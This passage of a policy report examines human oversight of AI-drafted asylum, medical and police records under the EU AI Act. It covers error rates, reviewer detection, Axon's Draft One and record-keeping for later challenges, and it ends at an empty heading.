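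Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to AI systems in general, including the exempt interview tools described earlier. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's comparison requires only measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and expressly does not require them to guarantee any individual's level. Article 4 is now a weak safeguard for exempt tools, but Article 26(2) still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence. A one-hour course that might satisfy Article 4 would not be enough for Article 26 if the overseer still could not recognise the system's typical errors.

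Article 99 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provider's duties or of Article 26. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Article 99 does not list Articles 4 and 27, so penalties for breaching them depend on national rules. Member states also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies. An asylum office might therefore face no fine for poor oversight, even though the company that sold it the software could face a large one.

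### One asylum office in practice

Suppose an asylum office buys a newly released AI assistant in 2028. The software is high-risk because it transcribes interviews, summarises them and flags doubtful statements. The office's 20 caseworkers each conduct three interviews a week, 60 in total, and a typical interview lasts three hours.

| Element | What the office does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Named overseers | Two senior caseworkers each spend 19 hours a week on oversight, and a trained deputy covers absences | Article 26(2) |
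| Check before signing | The interviewer compares the draft with the recording, using the method in the instructions | Article 26(1) |
| Caseload | The schedule leaves half a day after each interview for the check | "Necessary support" in Article 26(2); the Act sets no figure |
| Power to reject | Any caseworker can discard a draft without approval and write from the recording | Articles 14(4)(d) and 26(2) |
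| Escalation | Caseworkers report serious errors to an overseer the same day; overseers can switch off a function or language | Article 26(5); the office chose the deadline |

The office separates the people who sign records from the people who oversee the system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a study of the roles people play in AI systems, gives a reason for this by defining an overseer as someone who can intervene but is not a necessary link in every decision. By this definition, a caseworker whose signature completes each record is part of the ordinary process and does not oversee it.

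By contrast, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, counts approval of each individual output as human oversight and usually recommends it for high-risk systems. The Act's wording allows either view. The office benefits from both approaches, because caseworkers can correct individual records while overseers look for patterns.

Each week, the overseers choose six records at random and compare them in full with the recordings. At about four hours each, this takes 24 of their combined 38 hours. They spend the rest answering questions, studying rejected drafts and training colleagues. If a fault affects 5% of records and the overseers spot every error in the records they check, they have only about a 26% chance of finding the fault in one week and about a 71% chance over four weeks. Sampling is useful for finding recurring faults, but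 most individual errors will reach the file unless the caseworkers catch them.

In one week, an overseer finds two Spanish transcripts with *pagó* ("paid") where the applicant said *pegó* ("hit"). She switches off Spanish transcription that afternoon and tells the head of the office and the provider. Her colleagues then search the adopted Spanish records for *pagó* and listen to the matching passages. If one of the errors contributed to a refusal, the office must consider whether to report a serious incident, and the caseworker must reopen the record even if the office decides the legal threshold for reporting was not met.

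Another office could assign responsibilities just as clearly on paper but have much weaker oversight. It might put its head of IT in charge of oversight, who can switch off the software but has no access to case files and speaks none of the applicants' languages. Its caseworkers may also have the power to reject a draft, but they cannot use it effectively if they have only ten minutes to check a three-hour interview.

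### Extending the two-person check to records

Article 14(5) contains the Act's most specific oversight rule, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

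Extending the rule to records would take far more work. Two people can each compare a pair of photographs fairly quickly, but checking an interview record means listening to hours of speech. In the invented office, a full second check of every record would take 240 hours a week, or more than six full-time posts. The second person would also have to start from the recording, because someone who sees only the first reviewer's corrected text may accept the same mistakes.

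If two reviewers each missed one error in five and their mistakes were independent, both would miss one error in 25. Reviewers who read the same fluent draft will probably miss some of the same errors, so the benefit of a second reviewer would be smaller.

Deployers could save staff time by requiring a second check only when an official intends to rely on a disputed or decisive passage. If an office plans to refuse a claim because an applicant contradicted herself, a second person could listen to both statements in perhaps twenty minutes. This would catch the false contradiction between *pegó* and *pagó*, but not an important fact missing from a summary, because nobody would know which passage to play. To check summaries, the second person could listen to the whole recording for a random sample of refusals.

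### Whether the law can require effective oversight

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They welcome research-based safeguards but argue that the Act assigns responsibility for this bias poorly. The Act explicitly requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, but tiredness, workload and the working environment depend largely on the deployer. They also fear that providers will treat the duty as an instruction to mention automation bias in the manual.

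One proposal is to read Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers must also address the causes of over-reliance that they control. This reading is sensible, because "necessary support" would mean little if it didn't include time to check. But the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the courts have yet to settle the point. Deployers also need to prevent excessive distrust, because an official who distrusts every draft may replace an accurate transcript with her own faulty memory.

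Automation bias is also hard to prove. An official may miss a single error for many reasons, and psychologists normally need many decisions to show a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could instead examine the conditions of oversight, including the time stamps on decisions. If a caseworker signed the record of a three-hour interview four minutes after the draft appeared, she did not check the whole draft against the recording. A longer gap would not prove that she did, since the draft may simply have been open on her screen.

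*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test whether oversight meets the law. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button. Checklists are easy to use, but an office could tick every box while its overseers miss serious errors. An empirical test measures how often overseers detect and correct bad outputs. This gives better evidence but needs time and expertise, and the results may not hold in another setting or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding empirical tests where the checklist results are unclear.

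*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist of questions for hiring systems. One question requires the user to match each identified risk with an oversight measure, which can expose gaps. For example, an asylum office might find that it has a measure for misheard words but none for omissions.

Testing is also difficult because testers often don't know the right answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. This is less of a problem for transcripts than for summaries or risk ratings, because testers can use the recording to count the errors that an overseer misses. A supervisory authority could therefore require evidence of effective oversight for transcripts without waiting for agreement on how to test oversight of other outputs.

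AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs so that the deployer can test whether staff notice. It would confine the mode to test environments, because a planted error could cause harm in a live case. An office could run a similar exercise without the provider's help by changing *pegó* to *pagó* in the transcript of an old interview that it may lawfully use for training. People who know they are taking a test may read more carefully than usual, so a good score is weaker evidence than a bad one.

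Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, raised a more basic objection in a 2022 article. He argued that policies requiring human oversight rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) recounts his conclusion that these policies can legitimise flawed systems and help agencies avoid accountability. For instance, a ministry might buy a summarisation tool that invents a statement in one interview out of fifty. The ministry would have to defend that error rate if it had no reviewers, but with them it can describe the system as safe and blame the caseworker who signed the false record.

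Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for language about a "human in the loop" that makes a system look better than it is. They recommend asking what effect the human has and what evidence supports the answer. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should show that it is appropriate and that evidence supports their oversight plans, and then seek public approval. Article 27 is much weaker because it requires deployers to describe their oversight but not to show that it works.

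One reply is that Article 14 already rules out the empty oversight that Green criticises. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that rubber-stamping does not meet the standard of "effectively overseen". It adds that well-run oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which at first sight requires only a human in the decision chain. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems concern processes or documents, but Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, classified 8 of the 12 in Article 14 as addressing risks specific to AI.

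The Act also limits how far a provider can use reviewers to excuse a bad system. A high-risk system must meet the accuracy requirements in Article 15 whether or not anyone reviews its output, and Article 14(2) presents oversight as a safeguard particularly for risks that remain after the other requirements are applied. These replies are persuasive readings of the law, but they answer Green's objection only if authorities test whether oversight works.

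His criticism applies more strongly to exempt tools, because the expectation that someone will review their output helps to remove the legal duty to make that review effective. Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise Article 6(3) for overlooking automation bias.

### The missing standards and guidelines

The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). An earlier plan combined oversight with logging and transparency, but the draft on logging is now a separate part (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

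The draft's contents list, published by DIN, includes clauses on overload, on reviewing who has oversight duties, and on testing for automation bias. The testing clause is close to what Laux and Ruschemeier wanted, since they called for standards to refer to current research and raised the possibility of empirical tests. The draft also has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs. Its clause on keeping human reviewers independent is in the part on remote biometric identification, so it would not apply to a second reader of interview records.

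The standard will help deployers only indirectly. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page on the same draft, describes it as mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service. Providers will benefit from the presumption of compliance once the Commission cites the final standard in the Official Journal, but the Act has no such presumption for deployers' duties under Article 26. An asylum office could buy a system that meets the standard and still breach the Act by giving its staff no time to oversee it. International guidance is also unfinished. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) ended on 16 February 2026.

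The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification, and the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers will follow. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists these later guidelines and a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment among its projects for 2026, but neither appears to have been published by early December. The Commission could make the guidelines useful for records by specifying when a deployer must test its overseers, how to set a workable caseload, and whether the person who signs a record can be its only overseer.

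## Checking a record against its source before it is adopted

The official who signs an AI draft is often the last person who has both the draft and its source in front of her. Article 26 of the AI Act requires her employer to ensure that she has the necessary competence and support, but it does not set a method for checking the draft, and the method largely determines which errors she can find.

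### What a reviewer must do to find each error

Someone who reads only the draft will notice an error if it contradicts another part of the draft or something she already knows. To find any other error, she needs the source.

| Error | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|
| Misheard word | Play the passage, because a transcript of the same audio may repeat the mistake |
| Wrong speaker | Play the passage and compare the voices, or watch the video |
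| Mistranslation | Compare the translation with the original words, knowing both languages |
| Invented content | Find the words in the source that support each statement in the draft |
| Omission | Go through the source and look for each important fact in the draft |
| Changed wording | Compare the exact words, especially those about degree, certainty and time |

Most of these checks start from a sentence in the draft and look for its basis in the source. To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from the source and look for its facts in the draft, because a missing fact leaves no sentence to check.

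When an AI system invents a plausible detail, the detail appears in the record but doesn't look wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial ambient scribes in *One note in three*. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. Another doctor might then withhold aspirin from a patient with a suspected heart attack. Two of the scribes also described physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls.

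Software can also add a reason that its source doesn't give. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes a case from a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers told the software that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility, but did not say why. The software wrote that the victim had refused transport, which a prosecutor might take as a sign that the injuries were minor.

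A single changed word may mislead a reader. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' files, and one summary changed the description of a narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe". The physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often left out patients' social circumstances and worries, normal findings, and symptoms patients had described. A colleague who later reads such a note can't tell whether the patient never mentioned her worries or the scribe left them out.

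### How often AI drafts contain errors

Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI systems, made the most detailed recent count. They put 142 recorded, simulated or invented consultations through the three scribes, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors. That model and one from another company then each tried to refute every important one, and a third model settled disagreements. After this process, 177 notes (31.3%) still had at least one error. Some of the errors were invented names, sexes and dates, which patient files might have prevented if the scribes had had them. Excluding these errors lowers the figure to 24.8%.

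Two clinicians separately checked small samples and confirmed 32 of the 33 errors they saw. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors, so the true rate may be higher than 31.3%. However, the clinicians may have tended to agree with whatever the researchers showed them.

The choice of standard for counting errors matters even more. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of the notes again with different instructions and models, the share with at least one error ranged from 28% to 97%. A buyer who compares two vendors' error rates without knowing how each counted errors may learn very little about the products.

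Standards also affect which errors appear most common. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this count but between 54% and 86% in three earlier audits by human reviewers. The results are closer when researchers count affected notes. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports 18% for a pilot of an older system in July and August 2024, in which 31 physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes the scribe had helped them write.

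Users' estimates of how often they find and correct errors vary widely. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who use these tools, 44% reported finding errors in between 10% and 30% of their documentation. While 41% corrected nearly every document, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Those who corrected few may have better software or easier patients, or may be reading less carefully. Over a third noticed more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and social workers also often meet several people at once.

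In social work, there are accounts of errors but no measured error rates. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish councils between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for social care. CARE (2026), a British charity, reports that the study found false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records, and that 85 local authorities use AI transcription tools. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, adds that the interviewees differed widely on how accurate the tools were. Interviews can show that a false warning reached a file, but measuring how often this happens would require comparing many records with their recordings.

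Notes written by people can also differ from what was said. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI models compare two sets of clinician-written notes, 98 in total, with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one important way, and the two sets averaged about 11 and 7 such differences per note. Some may have been deliberate, because a good note is shorter than the conversation. But an office that rejects an AI tool because it makes errors can't assume that its staff make fewer.

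### How well reviewers catch errors

Reviewers do not reliably catch errors in AI drafts. In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and asked physicians to review them. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors and missed omissions about as often as factual mistakes. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result reflects the reviewers' performance more than the model's, and later improvements in models do not make it obsolete.

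Experienced police officers had similar trouble in the Carnegie Mellon project when researchers gave them reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The Federation of American Scientists gives no detection rates, and notes that the officers were in a university exercise and had no training in editing AI text. Training might help, but few police forces could currently say how much.

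A confident suggestion can also sway an expert's judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from about 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Rating an image is different from checking a report, and the researchers made wrong suggestions unusually common. But the design resembles the situation of a caseworker who has seen many good drafts and then gets a bad one.

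Human review has worked better for speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition mistakes are probably easier to spot because they often leave a word that makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a language model tends to write sentences that read well. So it would be risky to expect the same improvement from people who review summaries.

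### Draft One and the officer's signature

Axon, which dominates the American market for police body cameras, sells Draft One, the best-known software for drafting police reports. Draft One relies heavily on the officer's review. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) describes how it works. The officer selects a body-camera file, and the software transcribes the audio. A language model, which in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4, turns the transcript into a first-person account. The officer then edits the account and swears that it is true.

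An Oklahoma City sergeant told Fortune (2024) that the software took eight seconds to draft a report that would normally have taken him 30 to 45 minutes. He called the draft completely accurate, although it included a colleague's remark about the colour of the suspects' car that he did not remember hearing. The remark may well have been on the recording, but he could not have confirmed it from memory. If the software had misheard "grey" as "green", he would have missed the error unless he replayed the audio.

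Draft One inserts bracketed prompts where the officer should add details, and it requires her to sign a statement that she has reviewed the text. The prompts are useful because the software does not analyse the video, but the EFF, an American digital rights organisation, notes that an officer can quickly delete them. The EFF also found that, at least three times, a bug had let officers bypass the protections against submitting unread reports. In 2024, the software was not available for felonies or arrests by default, but Axon executives said that most agencies using it had extended it to all incidents.

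The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which covers Seattle, decided these safeguards were not enough. In a September 2024 memo reproduced by GeekWire, senior prosecutor Daniel Clark told police forces that his office would not accept any report narrative written with AI. He had seen "an otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. Clark expected busy officers to miss such small errors and swear to the reports under penalty of perjury. A defence lawyer could use the mistake to attack the officer's honesty, and because Draft One does not keep its drafts, the officer could not prove that the software had made it.

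Axon replied that it had calibrated the model to minimise speculation and that an officer must edit, review and approve every report. This does not answer Clark's objection that the review might miss small errors. But he gave one example and no error rate, so the memo is better evidence that such errors can survive review than that they often do. The office was still refusing AI-assisted reports the following year, according to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station.

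Careful review also reduces the time that the software is supposed to save. In a randomised trial in one police department, officers with Draft One wrote their reports no faster. The EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, also saved no time, partly because officers had to add what they had seen but not said aloud. Doctors can lose time too. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations, in which AI-drafted replies often did not match what clinicians would have written.

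### Comparing ways to check

Only a full comparison with the source can catch every type of error in the table. This may be practical for a short consultation, but it takes longer than most reviewers spend. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, which is enough time to read and correct a note but not to replay a 15-minute consultation.

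The order of a full comparison also matters, as Fox and colleagues found when they tested AI models as checkers. When the models compared a flawed note with a correct one, they picked out added or altered content 79% to 94% of the time, but omissions only 50% to 63% of the time (chance is 50%). They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A human reviewer could do the same by noting the main facts from the recording before opening the draft, although nobody appears to have tested this on people.

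Even with the better method, AI checkers cannot replace a reviewer. One version detected 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another detected 36.9% but wrongly flagged 6.2%. These rates come from test notes, and Fox and colleagues found that the settings needed readjusting for notes from real products.

A faster approach is to link each sentence in the draft to a passage in the source. If a caseworker who knows Spanish clicks on "He did not pay me that night" and hears "*No me pegó esa noche*" ("He did not hit me that night"), she can correct the verb in seconds. Links do not help her find what the draft leaves out. They may also give false reassurance, because a sentence with a time stamp beside it looks as though somebody has checked it. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI analysis of police video, warns of this effect. A reviewer therefore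 has to open each link and decide whether the passage supports the whole sentence.

When there is no time to open every link, the reviewer can focus on the passages where errors are most common or most harmful. Fox and colleagues suggest that clinicians check allergies and medicines, physical examinations, the patient's identity, the diagnosis, and plans recorded as already carried out. In one example, a scribe recorded a heart test as done before the clinic had booked it. An asylum office might check dates, names, denials and apparent contradictions. Such a list saves time but can make reviewers less attentive to everything else, so the office should revise it when audits find new kinds of error.

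Those audits usually compare a sample of finished records with their sources. The police department in Boulder, Colorado, tried monthly audits against video footage. Like the asylum office's weekly sample, such audits find recurring faults but miss most individual errors.

A second reader can help with individual records if she has the source. Police supervisors normally approve reports. Adams and colleagues asked 92 supervisors, with an average of almost 22 years' experience of approving reports, to rate 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, officers had written 20 of them with Draft One. The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports. They rated these reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile, but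 approved about 22% of each kind.

The supervisors' doubts did not change their approval rates, which counts against the ACLU's view that the lower ratings are a sign that AI prose does not fool experienced managers. The difference in accuracy ratings is also modest evidence (p = 0.038), and the ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed rather than how well they matched the footage. A supervisor who sees only the finished text has little chance of discovering that an officer was not at the scene.

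Planted errors can test whether reviewers are paying attention. A police department can set Axon's Draft One to insert silly sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, which the officer must find and remove. Axon's chief executive admitted that most agencies did not want this feature. The Federation of American Scientists doubts how much it would achieve, because the planted sentences are unlike the errors that AI is likely to make. An officer can spot a flying squirrel by skimming, but needs to know what happened to spot an invented knife. Realistic errors, planted in the kind of test environment that AESIA recommends, would be a better test.

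An officer can also write or dictate her own account before she sees the draft. Stanley recommends this because a draft can contaminate her memory, which is a separate source of evidence. He suggests that officers record a spoken account and let software transcribe it, which would still save typing. Doctors' replies to patients show that a draft can steer the person who edits it. In Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, a study of 100 simulated cancer cases with GPT-4, now an old model, the replies doctors wrote themselves differed significantly in content from both the AI drafts and the replies they wrote with AI help.

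*Reducing the Impact of AI-Generated Misinformation on Memory and Perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 432 participants received an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or partly false. Those who read false details remembered the incident less accurately, particularly if they identified strongly with the police. Actively looking for errors or watching body-camera footage reduced the effect, but the researchers' conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as only partial.

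The experiment did not test whether writing one's own account first would help, and its participants had read about the incident rather than experienced it. But whether or not notes written before the draft help an officer's memory, they give her something to check the draft against. If she wrote that the suspect's hands were empty and the draft describes him holding a knife, she has a written reason to stop and watch the video.

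### The Home Office pilot

The British Home Office has tested its Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which uses a language model to condense interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages, on real asylum cases. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of this tool and a policy search tool between May and December 2024, so its results are for older models.

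The summarisation pilot had two eight-week phases in the same two offices. In the first phase, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Across both phases, they logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Reviewing transcripts took 23 minutes (32%) less on average with the tool, which implies that it took about 72 minutes without it.

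Technical specialists checked every summary before the decision-makers saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without AI. Only 26 users answered a survey, and about six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. Just 42% of respondents thought the summaries contained the right amount of information, although 65% wanted to keep using the tool.

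The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions in a sample it reviewed. However, specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be faulty, so the pilot did not test whether decision-makers would have noticed the faults themselves. The interviewees did not think the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of their own automation bias. The evaluation also relied on self-reported data from offices chosen for their availability, and it was too small to compare outcomes for most groups of applicants.

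The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, so a reader who doubted a sentence had to search dozens of pages for its basis. Some users said the omission reduced the time they saved. References would make such checks much faster, and the Home Office said it could reconsider leaving them out.

On 20 April 2026, a Home Office minister, Norris, answered a question in Parliament about error rates with the pilot's figures and said that the tool was not yet in operational use (*Asylum*, 2026). It became operational on 27 April. Another member of Parliament had asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from caseworkers. Norris replied that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks cover interviews and decisions. He did not say whether specialists would still check every summary.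 If they no longer do, summaries like the 9% they removed in the pilot will now reach decision-makers, unless the tool has improved.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an office produces 1,000 summaries and 90 are faulty, the same proportion that the Home Office specialists removed. The detection rates below are assumptions, though the lowest is close to the rate at which the physicians caught planted errors in patient messages.

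| Share of faulty summaries each reader catches | Faulty summaries left after one reader | Left after two readers, if their misses are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63 | 44 |
| 60% | 36 | 14 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 |

The last column is too optimistic, because some errors are hard for every reader to catch. Suppose 45 summaries contain a wrong word, which each reader catches 90% of the time, and 45 omit a fact, which each reader catches 30% of the time. Each reader still catches 60% overall, so one reader leaves 36 faulty summaries. But two readers leave about 22 instead of 14, nearly all of them with omissions, even if the readers work separately.

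AI reviewers show the same pattern. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions. People may find different errors hard, since the physicians in Biro's experiment missed omissions no more often than other errors. But a second reader will still be least useful for the errors that most readers miss.

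Checking every summary in full takes longer than the time the summaries save. At 23 minutes saved per summary, 1,000 summaries save about 383 hours. A 50-page transcript with 300 words a page takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute, so a separate reader who compares every summary with its transcript needs at least 1,000 hours. Checking 38% of the summaries uses up the time saved, and even if the reader catches every error in those, about 55 faulty summaries remain among the rest. If the reader listens to three-hour recordings instead, checking 13% of the summaries uses up the time saved.

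Checking linked passages would take less time. If a summary has 20 statements and each takes 30 seconds to check, the reader needs ten minutes and the office keeps 13 of the 23 minutes saved. She could find most inventions and changed words this way, but not omissions.

The decision-maker could find omissions herself, without a separate reader, during the full reading of the evidence that Norris describes as compulsory. She would need to read the transcript before the summary and note the important facts as she goes. If she reads the summary first and then skims the transcript for the same points, she may confirm every sentence of the summary and not notice that it omits the cousin's arrest.

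## Keeping recordings, drafts and logs for a later challenge

If the official who signs a record misses an error, the affected person may have to prove it months or years later. Her chances of proving it depend on what the deployer has kept. A recording can show that a sentence is wrong, while drafts and logs mostly help explain how the sentence got into the file.

### What each item can prove

Suppose the police report in the earlier example has the woman saying "He did not pay me that night", and she insists that she said *pegó* ("hit"), not *pagó* ("paid"). The table ranks six items by how much they would help her.

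| Item | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Source recording | She said *pegó*, so the sentence is wrong | Whether the software or the officer made the mistake |
| First AI draft | Whether "pay" was there before the officer edited the text | What she said |
| Edit history | When "hit" became "pay" and under whose account, or that nobody changed the sentence | Whether an officer who changed nothing had checked it |
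| Reviewer's identity | Whom to question, and whether that person knows Spanish | Whether the reviewer played the passage |
| System version and settings | Which other reports may have the same fault | What happened to this sentence |
| Event log | The software processed the file at 21:14 and the officer signed at 21:18 | Any of the words |

If the recording is gone, the first draft matters more, but it may help either side. A draft with "hit" would support the woman, because someone must have changed the word later. A draft with "pay" would match the signed report and seem to confirm it, although the officer may have copied the software's mistake.

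The first draft also matters to the officer. The King County prosecutor worried that an honest officer could not prove that the software had made a mistake. Conversely, EFF worries that an officer whose testimony contradicts her report could falsely claim that the AI wrote the contradictory part. A saved draft would help in both cases by showing what the AI wrote.

Running the recording through the software again is a poor substitute for keeping the original draft. A language model can produce different text from the same audio, and the vendor may have replaced the model. Even if the new draft contains "hit", the original may have contained "pay". An expert who knows the version and settings could repeat the test many times, but would learn only how often the mistake occurs.

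### The AI Act's logging rules

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. These purposes concern the system's performance more than any one person's file. Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to include the system's output, so an entry such as "draft created, 21:14" may be enough.

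The Act sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification. These logs must record the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no similar rule for interview records. Such a rule could require the log to identify the recording, the draft and the reviewer.

Under Article 26(6) of the EU AI Act, deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The minimum is six months, unless EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. A vendor that runs the software on its own servers may control the logs, so a police force should secure access to them in the contract. These log-keeping duties, like the Act's other high-risk duties, probably do not apply to software that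 only drafts police reports.

Police forces in the EU must also comply with Article 25 of the older Law Enforcement Directive, however the AI Act classifies their software. The article requires them to log when someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data in an automated system. They can use these logs in criminal proceedings. Such a log might show that someone altered the woman's statement at 21:16, but the Directive does not require the log to preserve the old wording.

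### Why a log may not answer the question

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) explains why even a complete list of events may not settle a dispute. The paper is about AI agents, but its argument also applies to software that writes records. A log can be used to answer a yes-or-no question about particular events only if it labels them in a way that connects them to the legal question and shows the relation between them that the answer depends on.

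In his main example, one AI agent reads confidential documents about a deal and another sends a message to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted, and an ordinary log lists both. The legal question is whether the message used information from the documents. The log does not show this, and making it longer or tamper-proof would not help.

A court might similarly ask whether the officer checked the woman's words before signing. An ordinary log might show that he opened the recording at 21:15. To be useful, the log would also have to record which passage he played and link it to the corresponding sentence in the draft. The court could then see that he had played the passage with *pegó* and left "pay" in the report, but not whether he was listening.

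Janssen presents his criterion as necessary but not sufficient, because a well-structured log can still be incomplete or false. He also concedes that Article 12 does not require this much detail. He relies mainly on Article 14, which covers human oversight. He argues that an organisation cannot use a log to prove that effective oversight was possible if the log cannot show whether anyone had the authority and time to intervene.

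The argument is logically convincing, but Janssen has not yet reported results from his planned experiment, in which three expert panels would try to answer the same questions from different kinds of log. The argument also applies only to steps that a system can record. He excludes summaries that lose track of their sources and text that people move between screens, unless the system captures these steps. Both are common when officials write records. A playable recording would help the woman more than even an excellent log, but the log could help a supervisor find out whether officers check drafts at all.

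### EFF's investigation of Draft One

Whether drafts are kept for a later challenge depends heavily on the vendor's design. In July 2025, EFF reported, based on Axon's manuals and documents from police departments, that Axon's Draft One saved neither its first draft of a police report nor later versions. Officers copied the text into their reports, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window.

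Axon had been open about this with police. One of its product managers told a roundtable that the company did not store original drafts "by design", because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon manager argued that nobody would require an officer using a word processor to save every version. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, whereas with Draft One, the software writes one version and the officer another.

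EFF has the better argument, because an officer can explain in court why she changed her own wording, but not why the software chose a word. Keeping drafts is also less unusual than the comparison suggests. In England and Wales, the code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires investigators to keep draft witness statements if their content differs from the final version.

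Draft One's audit trail recorded when an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings, but not what the software had written. It was also hard to search. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which requires a disclosure in each report, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months by searching for the product's name. Axon tracked which reports used the software and exported the data for one police department that asked.

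The disclosures that make such a search possible are easy to remove. In *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, law professor Andrew Ferguson cites an investigative news report that police in Lafayette and in Fort Collins, Colorado, had intentionally turned the disclosures off.

### What Axon changed

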